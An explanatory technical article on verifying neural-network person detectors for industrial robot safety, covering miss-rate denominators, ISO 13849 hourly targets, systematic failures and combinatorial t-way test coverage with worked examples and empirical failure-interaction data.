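# Testing human detectors: coverage of listed conditions and the failures no list contains

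## Missed people, listed conditions and safety targets

A person detector is a program that marks where people appear in camera images. Engineers train a neural network on many labelled pictures, and this training determines the network's internal settings, with no written description of what a person looks like. For each new image, the network returns a set of boxes, each with a class such as "person" or "vehicle" and a confidence score. The surrounding software drops every box whose score falls below a threshold the engineers chose. Near a dangerous machine, any remaining "person" box inside the watched zone triggers a stop.

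*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes such a setup, built in a laboratory at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. Workers and driverless transport carts share the floor around a fixed robot arm, and three ceiling cameras watch the arm from different angles. The arm must stop when a person comes near but can keep moving when a cart does, since a collision between the arm and a cart endangers nobody. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* that conventional zone protection treats everything that enters as a person. Much of the appeal of a learned detector is that it can tell people from carts.

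A human detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm stops the arm when nobody is there and wastes production time, while a miss can leave the arm moving as someone walks towards it. Lowering the detection threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Brandt (2023), in *The dual aspects of robot safety*, written for the robot maker Universal Robots, warns that needless stops annoy people enough to make them bypass or disable the protection. Some misses are harmless because the arm is idle or the worker is far from it. A *dangerous miss* is a failure to detect a person when the machine had to detect them to avoid harm.

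### Per image, per encounter, per hour

A miss rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. Kurzidem and colleagues ran their detection on 2,520 images containing 7,532 labelled people and counted 1,897 misses, about 25 per cent. This is the miss rate per image of a person, in a collection they had deliberately filled with hard cases, such as workers behind boxes or in clothing that covered them completely. It does not give the miss rate per *encounter*, meaning one occasion on which a person comes within the watched zone, because a worker who walks up to the arm may appear in a hundred images and a few early detections are enough. Neither rate gives the number of dangerous misses per hour, which also depends on how often people come near.

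Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the step from images to encounters for an aircraft system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while they taxi. The safety assessment tolerates a failure to confirm the sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The camera supplies twelve images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign when at least six of the twelve show it, so a failure takes seven or more misses. If each image fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of that is

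$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

Setting this equal to 0.0002 gives $p \approx 0.124$, which Pai rounds down to a requirement of 0.1. By this formula, a detector that misses one image in ten can meet a target 500 times stricter. The gain depends entirely on the misses being independent, and Pai concedes that those in successive video images are not. He uses the formula to set a requirement and insists that engineers check the finished system against real, correlated sequences.

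The number of dangerous misses per hour equals the number of encounters per hour in which detection matters, multiplied by the miss rate in those encounters. The same detector can therefore be acceptable in a hall that people enter twice a day and unacceptable beside a busy aisle.

### The hourly target

Machinery engineers usually state their safety targets as a probability of dangerous failure per hour, which Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, also describes as an average frequency of dangerous failures over time. ISO 13849-1 uses this measure to sort safety functions into Performance Levels from a to e. *PL (Performance Level)*, a page by the sensor manufacturer Keyence, reproduces the bands from the 2006 edition. Level a starts just below one in ten thousand per hour, and level e runs down to one in a hundred million. Level d covers the range from one in ten million to just below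 one in a million, and Thumm and colleagues give the same band for the 2023 edition.

People commonly cite level d for robots. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the international robotics committee, explains that the 2011 robot standards required it for all safety-related control functions. The 2025 editions largely replace that rule with a default for each function. For the protective stop, which a person detector would trigger, the default is still level d or its counterpart in a related standard, though a designer may depart from it after a fuller risk assessment.

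At the upper edge of level d, a machine would fail dangerously once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. Brandt adds that this limit applies to the whole safety function, so the camera, computer and brakes must share it. If we generously assume that the detector may use the whole limit, and that a worker comes within reach of the moving arm twenty times an hour, the detector may miss the worker at most once in twenty million encounters. Showing this by trials alone would take tens of millions of encounters.

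Thumm and colleagues show what it takes to derive such a number for a learned component. Their system, which predicts where a worker's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds, repeats its safety check every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. In 1.3 per cent of test cases at least one joint ended up outside the predicted region, which would be far too often if every such error meant an injury. So they estimated how often an error leads to contact by replaying the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot. Four replays ended in a contact that the system had judged impossible. Multiplying the three factors, with statistical margins, gives at most $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, just inside level d, for a person who spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's path. They call this necessary but not sufficient for level d. The test motions all came from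 one person in a public data set, so the billions of replays cover many positions but not how other people move. The system also assumes that one person is present throughout, so the figure covers errors in predicting a person's movements but not failures to detect the person.

### Faults that strike at random and faults that repeat

Engineers devised these hourly figures for hardware that wears out. No one can predict when a particular relay will stick or a circuit will fail, but across thousands of identical parts the failure times follow a stable distribution. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes definitions of such random hardware errors and of systematic errors from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Systematic errors follow deterministically from a cause and disappear only when someone changes the design, the manufacturing process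 or the way people operate the system. Software faults are the standard example. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) notes that existing standards therefore give no probabilistic targets for software. The same paper argues for giving learned components a target anyway, because systematic faults add to the real failure rate and some will almost certainly remain after testing.

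A detector's misses are systematic. Once training has ended the network is a fixed function, and Pai spells out the consequence: an input that produces a wrong answer today will produce the same wrong answer whenever it recurs. Probability enters only through the world, which supplies some inputs more often than others. Pai defines the failure probability accordingly, as

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x),$$

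where $x$ runs over all possible inputs, $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 if the network gets $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\Pr(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs. The rate belongs to the detector and the workplace together. Move the camera to another hall and the rate may change tenfold without any change in the software.

Camera noise and small movements make each image of a scene slightly different, so a detector may find a borderline worker in some frames and miss them in others. In a short video this can look like chance, but the results are still far from twelve independent coin tosses.

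Kurzidem and colleagues' risk assessment led them to level b, a limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They then raised their miss rate of 0.2518 to successive powers and found that at nine consecutive images the result, about four in a million, drops below the limit. But this compares a probability per run of nine images with a frequency per hour. With just three encounters an hour, each of them dangerous if missed, the total would already exceed the limit. By the same formula, two more images would satisfy level d. A formula that implies so much added safety from a fraction of a second of video deserves suspicion.

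The authors say that it holds only if the images are statistically independent, but their own examples, a worker crouching to tie a shoe and another carrying a box that hides most of the body, show that they are not. Two detectors that each miss 25 per cent of images can therefore differ greatly in how many people they miss. One that misses images at random will almost never miss the same person nine times in a row, while one that misses every image of every fourth person will still have missed a quarter of the people after nine images or nine hundred. Kurzidem and colleagues added a conventional motion detector as a fallback for unusual poses. This is a better remedy than more images because the motion detector fails for different reasons, although both detectors could miss a person lying motionless on the floor.

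### Describing a scene as a list

If misses have causes, one can try to list the causes. Take the hall with the robot arm again and describe each encounter by four *attributes*, or dimensions of variation, each with a few *values*:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Pose | standing, walking, crouching, lying |
| Clothing | work clothes, reflective vest, fire suit |
| Lighting | daylight, lamps, dim |
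| Occlusion | none, carried box |

A *cell* is a complete combination of conditions, such as a crouching worker in a fire suit under dim light with no box. The table yields 72 cells, but a rule that nobody carries a box while lying down removes nine, leaving 63. The list and its rules together are the *domain model*.

Testing every cell is feasible here but soon becomes impossible as attributes are added, so testers often test only some of the cells. *t-way coverage* is the share of all value combinations of any $t$ attributes that appear at least once in a test set. Full pairwise coverage ($t = 2$) requires every pose to appear with every type of clothing, every type of clothing with every lighting condition, and so on. Each test image contains six such pairs, and for this table twelve well-chosen tests contain every pair that the rule permits. A *covering test set* reaches full t-way coverage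 with far fewer tests than there are cells.

The *operational profile* describes how often each situation occurs in actual use, which none of the above covers. In this hall, people walking in work clothes under the lamps might make up nearly all encounters, with fire suits appearing only on drill days. There is also a *long tail* of situations that are each rare but together make up a share of encounters large enough to matter, such as a technician on his back reaching for a cable, a visitor in a wheelchair, or a painter half under a dust sheet.

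Some people argue that safety evidence should start from the list, because engineers can only train for, test and repair conditions they have named, and an average over ordinary days will hide the rare combination that injures someone. Others argue that only a measured failure rate, on encounters that occur as they would in use, shows how dangerous a detector is. To them, a coverage score records which conditions the testers thought of, and it can reach 100 per cent while the detector still misses people.

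### Five gaps in a fully covered list

The second camp's complaint breaks down into five separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The domain model may be missing an attribute. The table above has no entry for the background, and a worker in grey might go undetected against a grey machine in every pose and light. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), a paper about road vehicles, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the supplier Bosch call it practically impossible to determine the full set of relevant properties, because a description detailed enough to determine every pixel would be endless. A factory hall is more orderly than a street, but Kurzidem and colleagues also expect their list to grow as factors they had thought irrelevant, or had not thought of, turn out to affect detection. An *unlisted factor* is any attribute or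 value that affects detection but is absent from the domain model.

A list can also include an attribute but omit one of its values. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a list of road users from before the arrival of electric scooters, which had a row for the type of road user but did not include scooter riders. Limits on values can leave similar gaps. The Fraunhofer list includes speed of movement but caps walking at 1.6 metres per second, so it does not cover a worker who runs. Thumm and colleagues, following an assumption in another machinery standard, removed from their test data any motion in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres per second, so their hourly bound does not cover a person who lunges faster than that.

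The third gap is an untested interaction, because a failure may require more attributes to coincide than the testers combined. Suppose the detector finds workers who are crouching, wearing fire suits or in dim light, and workers with any two of these attributes, but misses a crouching worker in a fire suit in dim light. The twelve pairwise tests can contain at most twelve of the 36 combinations of pose, clothing and lighting, so there is a good chance that they omit this one. Raising $t$ to three would catch this failure but require more tests, and failures that need four attributes could still be missed.

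A cell that the testers covered still contains an enormous number of different images, and one success does not show that the detector will work on the others. Neural networks are brittle, so a change that leaves the meaning of a scene untouched can alter the output a great deal. Abrecht and colleagues mention a published case in which a network labelled a picture of a monkey as a person after someone pasted a guitar over it, and they describe objects that drop in and out of detection over a short stretch of video. Two crouching workers in fire suits under the same dim lamp differ in the angle of an arm or the fold of a sleeve. If the detector finds only one in ten such workers, the cell still counts as covered after a single lucky test.

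Finally, conditions may occur at different frequencies in the test set than in use. A test set built for coverage includes fire suits as often as work clothes, and a collection of hard cases like the one at Fraunhofer deliberately overrepresents ordinary difficulties. The share of failures in either therefore does not estimate a miss rate in Pai's sense, which weights each error by how often its input occurs. Abrecht and colleagues warn about heavy-tailed distributions, in which rare events carry too much probability to neglect. They also warn that frequencies drift with the seasons, with fashion and as sensors age, so a detector that passes every listed combination in June may face a different mixture of them in December.

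## What a test set covering all pairs guarantees

A camera that films a factory hall for a year may never record a crouching worker in a fire suit, since the year may contain only one fire drill, during which everybody stays upright. Testers who work from a list of conditions can include this pair and every other pair on the list in their test set, with surprisingly few tests. The method comes from software testing. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it for programs with many settings. Engineers at Bosch and elsewhere later applied it to images.

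### Twenty-five tests for 960 cells

This example uses the hall with the robot arm again, but with a longer list of conditions. The numbers at the head of the columns will help generate the tests.

| Attribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | standing | walking | crouching | kneeling | lying |
| Clothing | work clothes | reflective vest | dark overalls | fire suit | |
| Lighting | daylight | lamps | dim | backlight | |
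| Occlusion | none | carried box | shelf | machine part | |
| Distance | near | middle | far | | |

The attributes form 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 960 cells. A tester who staged ten scenes an hour would need twelve full working days to cover them, and one more attribute with four values would raise that to 48 days. There are far fewer pairs of values: pose and clothing form 20, clothing and lighting form 16, and all ten pairings of attributes form 159 in total. Every test fixes a value for each attribute, so it contains ten of these pairs. Covering all 159 takes at least 20 tests, because each of the 20 pairs of pose and clothing needs its own test, and 25 tests are enough.

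One way to find them is to let two numbers $a$ and $b$ each run from 0 to 4, which gives 25 tests, and to fill in each test by the rule

$$\text{pose}=a,\quad \text{clothing}=b,\quad \text{lighting}=a+b,\quad \text{occlusion}=a+2b,\quad \text{distance}=a+3b,$$

subtracting five whenever a result exceeds four, as often as necessary. Where a result has no entry in the table, such as clothing 4, the tester may choose any value.

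The rule works because any two of the five results determine $a$ and $b$. Suppose we want a crouching worker (2) in dim light (2). Then $a=2$ and $a+b=2$, so $b=0$. This test shows a crouching worker in work clothes, in dim light, far away and partly behind a shelf. We can find a test for every other pair in the same way.

The earlier rule that nobody carries a box while lying down removes 48 cells from this longer list but only one pair. One of the 25 tests breaks the rule because it has a worker in a reflective vest lying down far away in daylight with a box. We can replace the box with a shelf, but then we lose the pairings of the box with the vest, with daylight and with the far distance. Five other tests can use any occlusion, and putting a box into three of them restores these pairings, so 25 tests are still enough. With long lists and many rules, such repairs become hard to do by hand,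 and we need software for them.

The result so far is 25 abstract descriptions. Each must still be turned into an image, either by staging the scene with a volunteer or by rendering it in a simulator. The descriptions leave nearly every detail unspecified, so whoever makes the image must choose the worker's height, the background and the camera angle. Conditions missing from the list enter the test set through these choices.

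### Three conditions at once

The same 25 tests do much worse on combinations of three or more attributes.

| Attributes combined | Combinations on the list | Contained in one test | Lower limit on tests for full coverage | Most that 25 tests can contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 159 | 10 | 20 | 159 |
| 3 | 628 | 10 | 80 | 250 |
| 4 | 1,232 | 5 | 320 | 125 |
| 5 | 960 | 1 | 960 | 25 |

The test set can include at most 250 of the 628 three-way combinations, or about 40 per cent. It leaves out, for example, a crouching worker in a fire suit in dim light, because our rule puts such a worker in daylight however the free places are filled. Full three-way coverage needs at least 80 tests, since the 80 combinations of pose, clothing and lighting each need a separate test.

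Keeping a pairwise test set small can also reduce its coverage of larger combinations. Kuhn and colleagues compared a compact pairwise set with the same number of randomly drawn tests. The pairwise set contained slightly more of the three-way combinations, but only 43 per cent of the four-way combinations, against 50 per cent for the random tests. They conclude that a larger, less optimal covering set may find more failures because it happens to contain more of the higher combinations. Whether that matters depends on how many conditions it usually takes to cause a failure. Pairwise testing is justified if the answer is one or two, and the evidence for that comes mostly from conventional software.

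### Why the number of tests grows so slowly

For $k$ attributes, where attribute $i$ has $v_i$ values, the number of cells is the product of all the $v_i$. The number of t-way combinations is

$$\sum_{|S|=t}\ \prod_{i\in S} v_i ,$$

where $S$ runs over every choice of $t$ attributes. If every attribute has $v$ values this becomes $\binom{k}{t}v^t$, and each test contains $\binom{k}{t}$ of them. A covering test set can never have fewer tests than the product of the $t$ largest $v_i$.

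A short argument shows that it need not have many more. Draw $N$ tests at random, giving every value an equal chance. A single test contains a particular t-way combination with probability $v^{-t}$, so all $N$ tests miss it with probability $(1-v^{-t})^N$. The average number of missing combinations is therefore

$$\binom{k}{t}\,v^t\,(1-v^{-t})^N .$$

Once $N$ is large enough that this average is below one, at least one possible draw misses nothing, because the average would be at least one if every draw missed a combination. Solving for $N$ gives roughly $v^t \ln\!\big[\binom{k}{t}v^t\big]$, which is at most $t\,v^t\ln(kv)$. The number of attributes, $k$, appears only inside the logarithm. Kuhn and colleagues likewise state that the number of tests is proportional to $v^t \log k$.

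In their tables, the software needed 30 tests to cover all pairs of 10 attributes with four values each and 39 tests for 25 such attributes, while the number of cells rose from about a million to about $10^{15}$. Raising $t$ increases the number of tests far more than adding attributes does. With 10 attributes, covering all three-way combinations took 151 tests and covering all four-way combinations took 657, so each step multiplied the number of tests by four or five.

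*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of $k$ on/off attributes as the smallest $N$ for which $k \le \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2\rceil}$. Six tests are enough for ten attributes, and twenty are enough for 92,378. When rules forbid some of the pairs, the formula no longer applies and finding the smallest set becomes NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly in every case. Until recently the only exact approach to pairs with such rules was enumeration. The paper offers the first one based on integer programming, a standard technique for optimising whole-number choices. Most testers use programs that find a reasonably small set without proving that it is the smallest.

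### A child at a crossing

*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch, 2020) applies the method to a road scene from a European car-safety test, in which a child crosses in front of an approaching car at a junction with traffic lights. The paper describes the scene by ten attributes: time of day, fog, road surface, sky, rain, reflections, shadows, whether the person is an adult or child, whether they are walking, jogging or cycling, and contrast with the background. Their values combine into 11,520 cells. An illustrative rule that a wet or icy road always reflects light reduces these to 9,216, which contain 321 possible pairs of values. PICT, an open-source test generator, covered every pair with 21 tests and every three-way combination with 73. Four-way coverage took 210 tests and eight-way coverage took 4,393,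 nearly half of the remaining cells.

Bosch already had eight simulated scenes of this kind, which contained 175 of the 321 pairs (54.5 per cent). PICT could keep these eight and add 15 tests to cover the remaining pairs, for a total of 23, two more than if it had started from scratch.

The researchers then drew 100 random sets of tests of each size. Sets of 21 tests missed about 28.5 pairs on average, and sets of 50 missed about 3.2. Sets of 100, nearly five times the size of the covering set, usually covered every pair but occasionally missed one or two.

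A company that records millions of images can easily collect a hundred, so this experiment alone gives little reason to avoid random collection. But the draws treated every value as equally likely (the published averages fit this assumption closely), which is not true of streets or factories. If one encounter in a thousand involves a fire suit and one in fifty involves a crouching worker, and the two are unrelated, a crouching worker in a fire suit will turn up about once in 50,000 encounters. A covering set includes that combination in one of its 25 tests. The saving therefore comes mostly from rare conditions, which turn up slowly in ordinary recording but can be requested directly from a list.

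Another of their experiments concerns an attribute that the list had left out. A model of roads and lanes with 15 attributes had $1.8\times10^{12}$ cells and 6,604 pairs, and 420 tests covered all the pairs. The researchers added road friction as a sixteenth attribute, with the values very low, low, normal and high. When PICT built a new set from scratch, it still needed only 420 tests, because they had room to vary friction along with everything else. Reusing the old 420, which had all implicitly assumed normal friction, required 63 more. The researchers also ran ten trials in which they supposed that friction had varied at random in the old tests. Only one of those sets was incomplete, lacking a single pair out of 7,088.

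So forgetting an attribute takes little work to fix if someone notices it. The ten trials also suggest that a test set may cover more than its listed conditions when an unlisted condition varies a good deal. That much variation is far from certain in a single factory hall. If the volunteers are all tall, or all the pictures date from one summer, the forgotten attribute has the same value throughout, which is the worst case and the one that required 63 tests.

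### Why look at single tests

Gladisch and colleagues treat testing as verification, so they care about each individual test rather than an aggregate statistical result. They assume that the test set for a safety-critical function must contain every known and relevant effect and, where necessary, the interactions of these effects.

A rare condition hardly affects an average over ordinary footage, but a test set covering all pairs includes at least one test of it, so engineers can see when the detector fails, stage the scene again and collect more training images of it. They will need follow-up tests to find the cause, because a failed test contains ten pairs and any of them, or a larger combination, may be responsible.

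The guarantee also holds when the operational profile changes. If the hall switches to night shifts, the covering set still contains dim light with every pose. When regulators or customers ask whether the detector was tested on a kneeling worker in dark overalls, the tester can show them the picture.

### Auditing the data one already has

Coverage can also be used to check an existing collection for gaps. Gladisch and colleagues did this for Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes. Cityscapes has no detailed record of weather, pose or clothing, so they used its pixel labels, which assign every pixel to a class such as road, person, tunnel or sky. They treated each of 34 classes as an on/off attribute, present if it filled at least 50 pixels of the image. That gives 2,244 pairs. The 2,307 training images analysed contained 89.8 per cent of them, and the 464 validation images contained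 82.9 per cent. The larger AEV driving data set, with 10,557 images and 38 classes, contained 96.4 per cent of 2,812 pairs.

It is striking that so many images miss some pairs when so few tests can cover them all. PICT covered every pair for the 34 classes with only 13 tests, and the formula of Serra and colleagues gives a minimum of eight. Some of the gaps are artefacts. Cityscapes labels the recording car, which is in view in every training image, so each pair that requires its absence counts as missing. Three of the four extra images that PICT proposed for the training set leave the recording car out of view. Other gaps are real, such as the lack of tunnels in the validation set.

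A more serious limitation is that the presence of a label is a poor substitute for the attributes that matter. The class "person" doesn't record pose, clothing, distance or light, so a collection in which every pedestrian is an upright adult in sunshine could reach 100 per cent on this measure. Gladisch and colleagues say that they would have preferred real descriptive data and used the labels to show that the method scales to models of this size. Their audit does show that, but its percentages are not evidence about pedestrians.

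Coverage percentages can also count different things. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish the share of value combinations that appear from the share of attribute groups for which every value combination appears. One of their small test sets scores 79 per cent on the first measure and 33 per cent on the second. The 96.4 per cent reported for the AEV data is the first measure. The second is 86 per cent, because 602 of the 703 pairs of classes are complete.

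*Towards Safer Cities* (2026) describes a design process for urban driving data in which developers first work out the scenarios they want, then analyse existing data sets, and finally plan new recordings for the missing aspects. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), on route planners for automated vehicles, uses a distinction by de Gelder and colleagues between two kinds of coverage. The first is how much of the listed domain the recorded data contain, and the second is how much of the recorded data the list can describe. The audits of Cityscapes and AEV measure the first. Measuring the second on a year of footage from the factory would reveal the visitor in a wheelchair, because no entry on the list fits that encounter.

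### Weights for conditions that deserve more than one image

Under t-way coverage one image of a crouching worker in a fire suit counts as much as fifty. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, let experts demand more. They give each value $j$ of attribute $i$ a whole-number weight $W_i(j)$, and a combination of $k$ values requires as many images as the product of its weights. If crouching has weight 3 and the fire suit weight 2, a test set needs six images of crouching workers in fire suits. Their $k$-projection coverage is the share of all required images that the data supply:

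$$\mathrm{cov}^k(D)=\frac{\sum_{c}\min\big(n_D(c),\,W(c)\big)}{\sum_{c}W(c)} ,$$

where $c$ runs over every permitted combination of $k$ values, $n_D(c)$ is the number of images in the data set $D$ that contain it, and $W(c)$ is the product of the weights. Here $k$ means what $t$ has meant so far, and with all weights equal to one the measure is the same as t-way coverage.

Their worked example has six images and three attributes with three values each. Three of the images share one cell, two share another, and the last has a cell to itself. If every weight is 2, each of the nine single values needs two images, 18 in all. The six images supply 15, or 83 per cent, because surplus images of the same value do not count. Each of the 27 pairs of values needs four images, 108 in all, and the six images supply 18, or 17 per cent. High coverage of single values therefore does not guarantee high coverage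 of pairs.

Cheng and colleagues also work out how hard the computations are. Coverage of whole cells requires a number of images that grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and with rules in place even the exact percentage is #P-hard to compute, because someone must count how many cells the rules permit. For a fixed $k$ the required number of images grows only polynomially. Without rules, a computer can calculate the coverage in polynomial time, while with rules the problem is in NP, since the program need only check whether each small combination is possible. For 20 attributes with three values each, 3.5 billion cells shrink to 1,710 pairs. (The paper's figure for three-way combinations, 10,260, seems to be a slip, as the formula gives 30,780.)

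Filling the gaps is harder than measuring them. For single values, a simple procedure finds the smallest set of additions. For three-way combinations, it is NP-hard even to decide whether one new test can raise the coverage to a given level, even without rules. One method therefore uses an integer-programming solver to find the single most useful next test, adds it, and repeats. In a small driving example with six attributes, this method started with five images and added six, after which the eleven images covered every possible pair. A simulator staged each new scene, and its output went to a second program that can make the pictures look more realistic.

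The weights come from experts' opinions of how important a condition is, which need not match how often it occurs, and six images are still a small sample of what happens under that condition. *WM-Cov* (2026), a coverage measure for driving simulation, goes further and combines weighted coverage of single attributes with coverage of selected pairs in one score. Its attributes include how the vehicle behaved and how it failed, which is an improvement on counting conditions alone. But because the score averages several measures, a result of 95 per cent does not identify the missing combination. Only full coverage gives a guarantee for each combination on the list.

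### Comparing training data with test data

For a trained network there is a second set of data to consider, since it may do badly on combinations that its training images lacked. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure for this. Let $T_t$ be the t-way combinations in the new data and $S_t$ those in the training data. The set-difference coverage is

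$$\mathrm{SDCC}_t(T,S)=\frac{|T_t \setminus S_t|}{|T_t|},$$

the share of combinations in the new data that training never included. Zero means that the network has met all of them in training, and one means that it has met none. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, a workshop paper of May 2025, recount an example with aerial imagery. A model that learned to classify aircraft in Southern California got worse when its developers applied it to Northern California, while a model trained in the north lost nothing in the south. The northern images contained 10 per cent more of the south's pairs than the other way round.

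Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tested the idea on handwritten digits, which are easy to control but very different from people in a factory. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. Their list had four attributes: the digit, whether it belongs to a group with closed loops, how much ink it has, and its region in a compressed map of the images that another network had learned. An image counted as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of attribute values was absent from the upright digits.

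| Rotation | Covered images | Accuracy | Uncovered images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

At every angle the network did markedly worse on uncovered images, which is the best evidence here that missing pairs matter. But coverage did not guarantee accuracy. In the same table, the network got four out of five *covered* images wrong at 90 degrees, although its training had included all their pairs. Rotation was not on the list and entered only indirectly, through the region on the compressed map. When the researchers dropped the region attribute, the link between coverage and accuracy disappeared.

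Their attempts to use the measure in training had mixed results. A network trained on 12,000 images from three angles left 232 of 30,000 new images uncovered, while one trained on 9,000 images from a single angle left 1,337 uncovered. The three-angle network also scored 85 per cent on covered images, against 75 for the other. Part of that gain may come from the extra images, and one of its three angles was also among the test angles. Retraining on uncovered images alone brought no improvement, and mixing them into a random sample made the result worse. Sampling more broadly from the regions where uncovered images lay helped.

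Later work by the same group addresses two weaknesses of these measures. The first is the choice of attributes. Lanus and Freeman withheld one combination at a time from training and checked whether performance on it dropped. For aircraft in satellite images, resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both how many aircraft the model found and how many of its detections were right. Season affected only how many aircraft it found, and the steepest viewing angle affected neither. Such experiments can identify useless attributes on a list, but they can only test attributes that somebody has already recorded.

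The other weakness is that coverage records only whether a combination is present, not how often it occurs, and frequency affects learning systems. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how unevenly combinations occur in training data and found that skewed data sometimes hurt performance and sometimes improved it. Adding more data did not always remove the effect.

### The same hall, cut differently

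What covering all pairs guarantees depends on how the testers divided the conditions into attributes, so a report of full pairwise coverage means little without the list. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) gives an example from testing models that answer questions about images. If the picture variant and the question variant are each a single attribute, pairwise coverage requires every picture variant with every question variant, but if testers split each into a type of change and a degree of change, a smaller set meets the same criterion. The same is true of the factory list. If pose and clothing are merged into one attribute, "appearance", with 20 values, the hall still has 960 cells, but covering all pairs now takes at least 80 tests, because each appearance must be tested with each kind of lighting.

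Continuous conditions raise the same difficulty, since distance, for example, has no natural division into near, middle and far. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a safety document on AI in road vehicles, requires well-defined coverage of the operating domain but leaves the boundaries to standards for the particular field or, failing those, to expert judgement. If "far" begins at six metres and the detector starts to fail at twelve, a picture taken at seven metres counts as covering "far" but does not reveal the failure.

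Some researchers try to do without human categories. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method called CIT4DNN that learns a compressed representation of the images, divides it into regions of equal probability and covers the combinations of regions. This avoids arguments about where "far" begins, but the regions have no names, and because they are learned from existing images, they are unlikely to represent what those images lack. An older idea, covering combinations of activity inside the network, has fared worse. M$^3$-Test cites an evaluation in which raising this internal coverage did not necessarily help find defects, and instead judges a test set by the failures it exposes. *TestifAI* (2026), which studies image models under combined disturbances, objects that earlier combinatorial methods aim at diversity and coverage and do not predict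 how interacting disturbances affect a model.

### What full coverage establishes

Cody and colleagues define t-way coverage as $CC_t(D)=|D_t|/|U_t|$, where $D_t$ is the set of combinations in the test set $D$ and $U_t$ is the set of all combinations that the domain model permits. The formula does not depend on the detector, so engineers can calculate coverage before they have trained one. Coverage of the 25 factory images is 100 per cent whether a detector finds the worker in all of them or in none.

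Coverage is evidence about a detector only when combined with the test results, and even perfect results give limited information. If the detector passes all 25 tests, then for each of the 159 pairs it has found the person in at least one image. But a pair such as a worker lying against backlight belongs to 48 cells, which differ in clothing, occlusion and distance. The test set may contain only one of these cells, in a single image, leaving the other 47 untried. Coverage also does not determine how small a failure probability 25 passes can support, which is a statistical question.

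If the testers have described their images correctly, full pairwise coverage means that every permitted pair of listed values occurred at least once in the test set, under whatever unlisted conditions were present when they took the pictures.

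## How many conditions combine to cause a failure

Pairwise testing of the factory hall assumes that one or two conditions are usually enough to cause a miss. The evidence for this assumption begins with failure records of ordinary software.

### Six collections of software failures

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure in 329 error reports. The reports came from a large NASA system, then in development, for storing and analysing scientific data. If a microwave oven's controller fails only when someone sets the power to high and the time to 20 minutes, the number is two. They compared their result with earlier counts, and the NIST guide by Kuhn and colleagues brings together six such collections of failures. The table shows the percentage of failures in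 each collection that needed no more than the given number of conditions.

| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (109 recalls) | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Web browser (194 bugs) | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server (171 bugs) | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system (329 reports) | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network protocols | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
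| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

The medical figures cover 15 years of recalls in US Food and Drug Administration records. Only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices came with enough detail to count the conditions. Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, took the browser and server figures from the public bug databases of Mozilla and Apache. Researchers planted the collision-avoidance errors, as Kuhn notes in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*. He calls the whole body of evidence "certainly not conclusive".

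The guide calls this pattern the *interaction rule*. Most failures come from a single factor or from two acting together, and progressively fewer come from three or more. A separate count of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker disable a program, fits the rule even better, with 93 per cent needing one condition and 99 per cent at most two. NIST reports on its website that it has never seen a failure that took more than six factors. It calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", within reason, but *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* cautions that they do not guarantee finding every defect.

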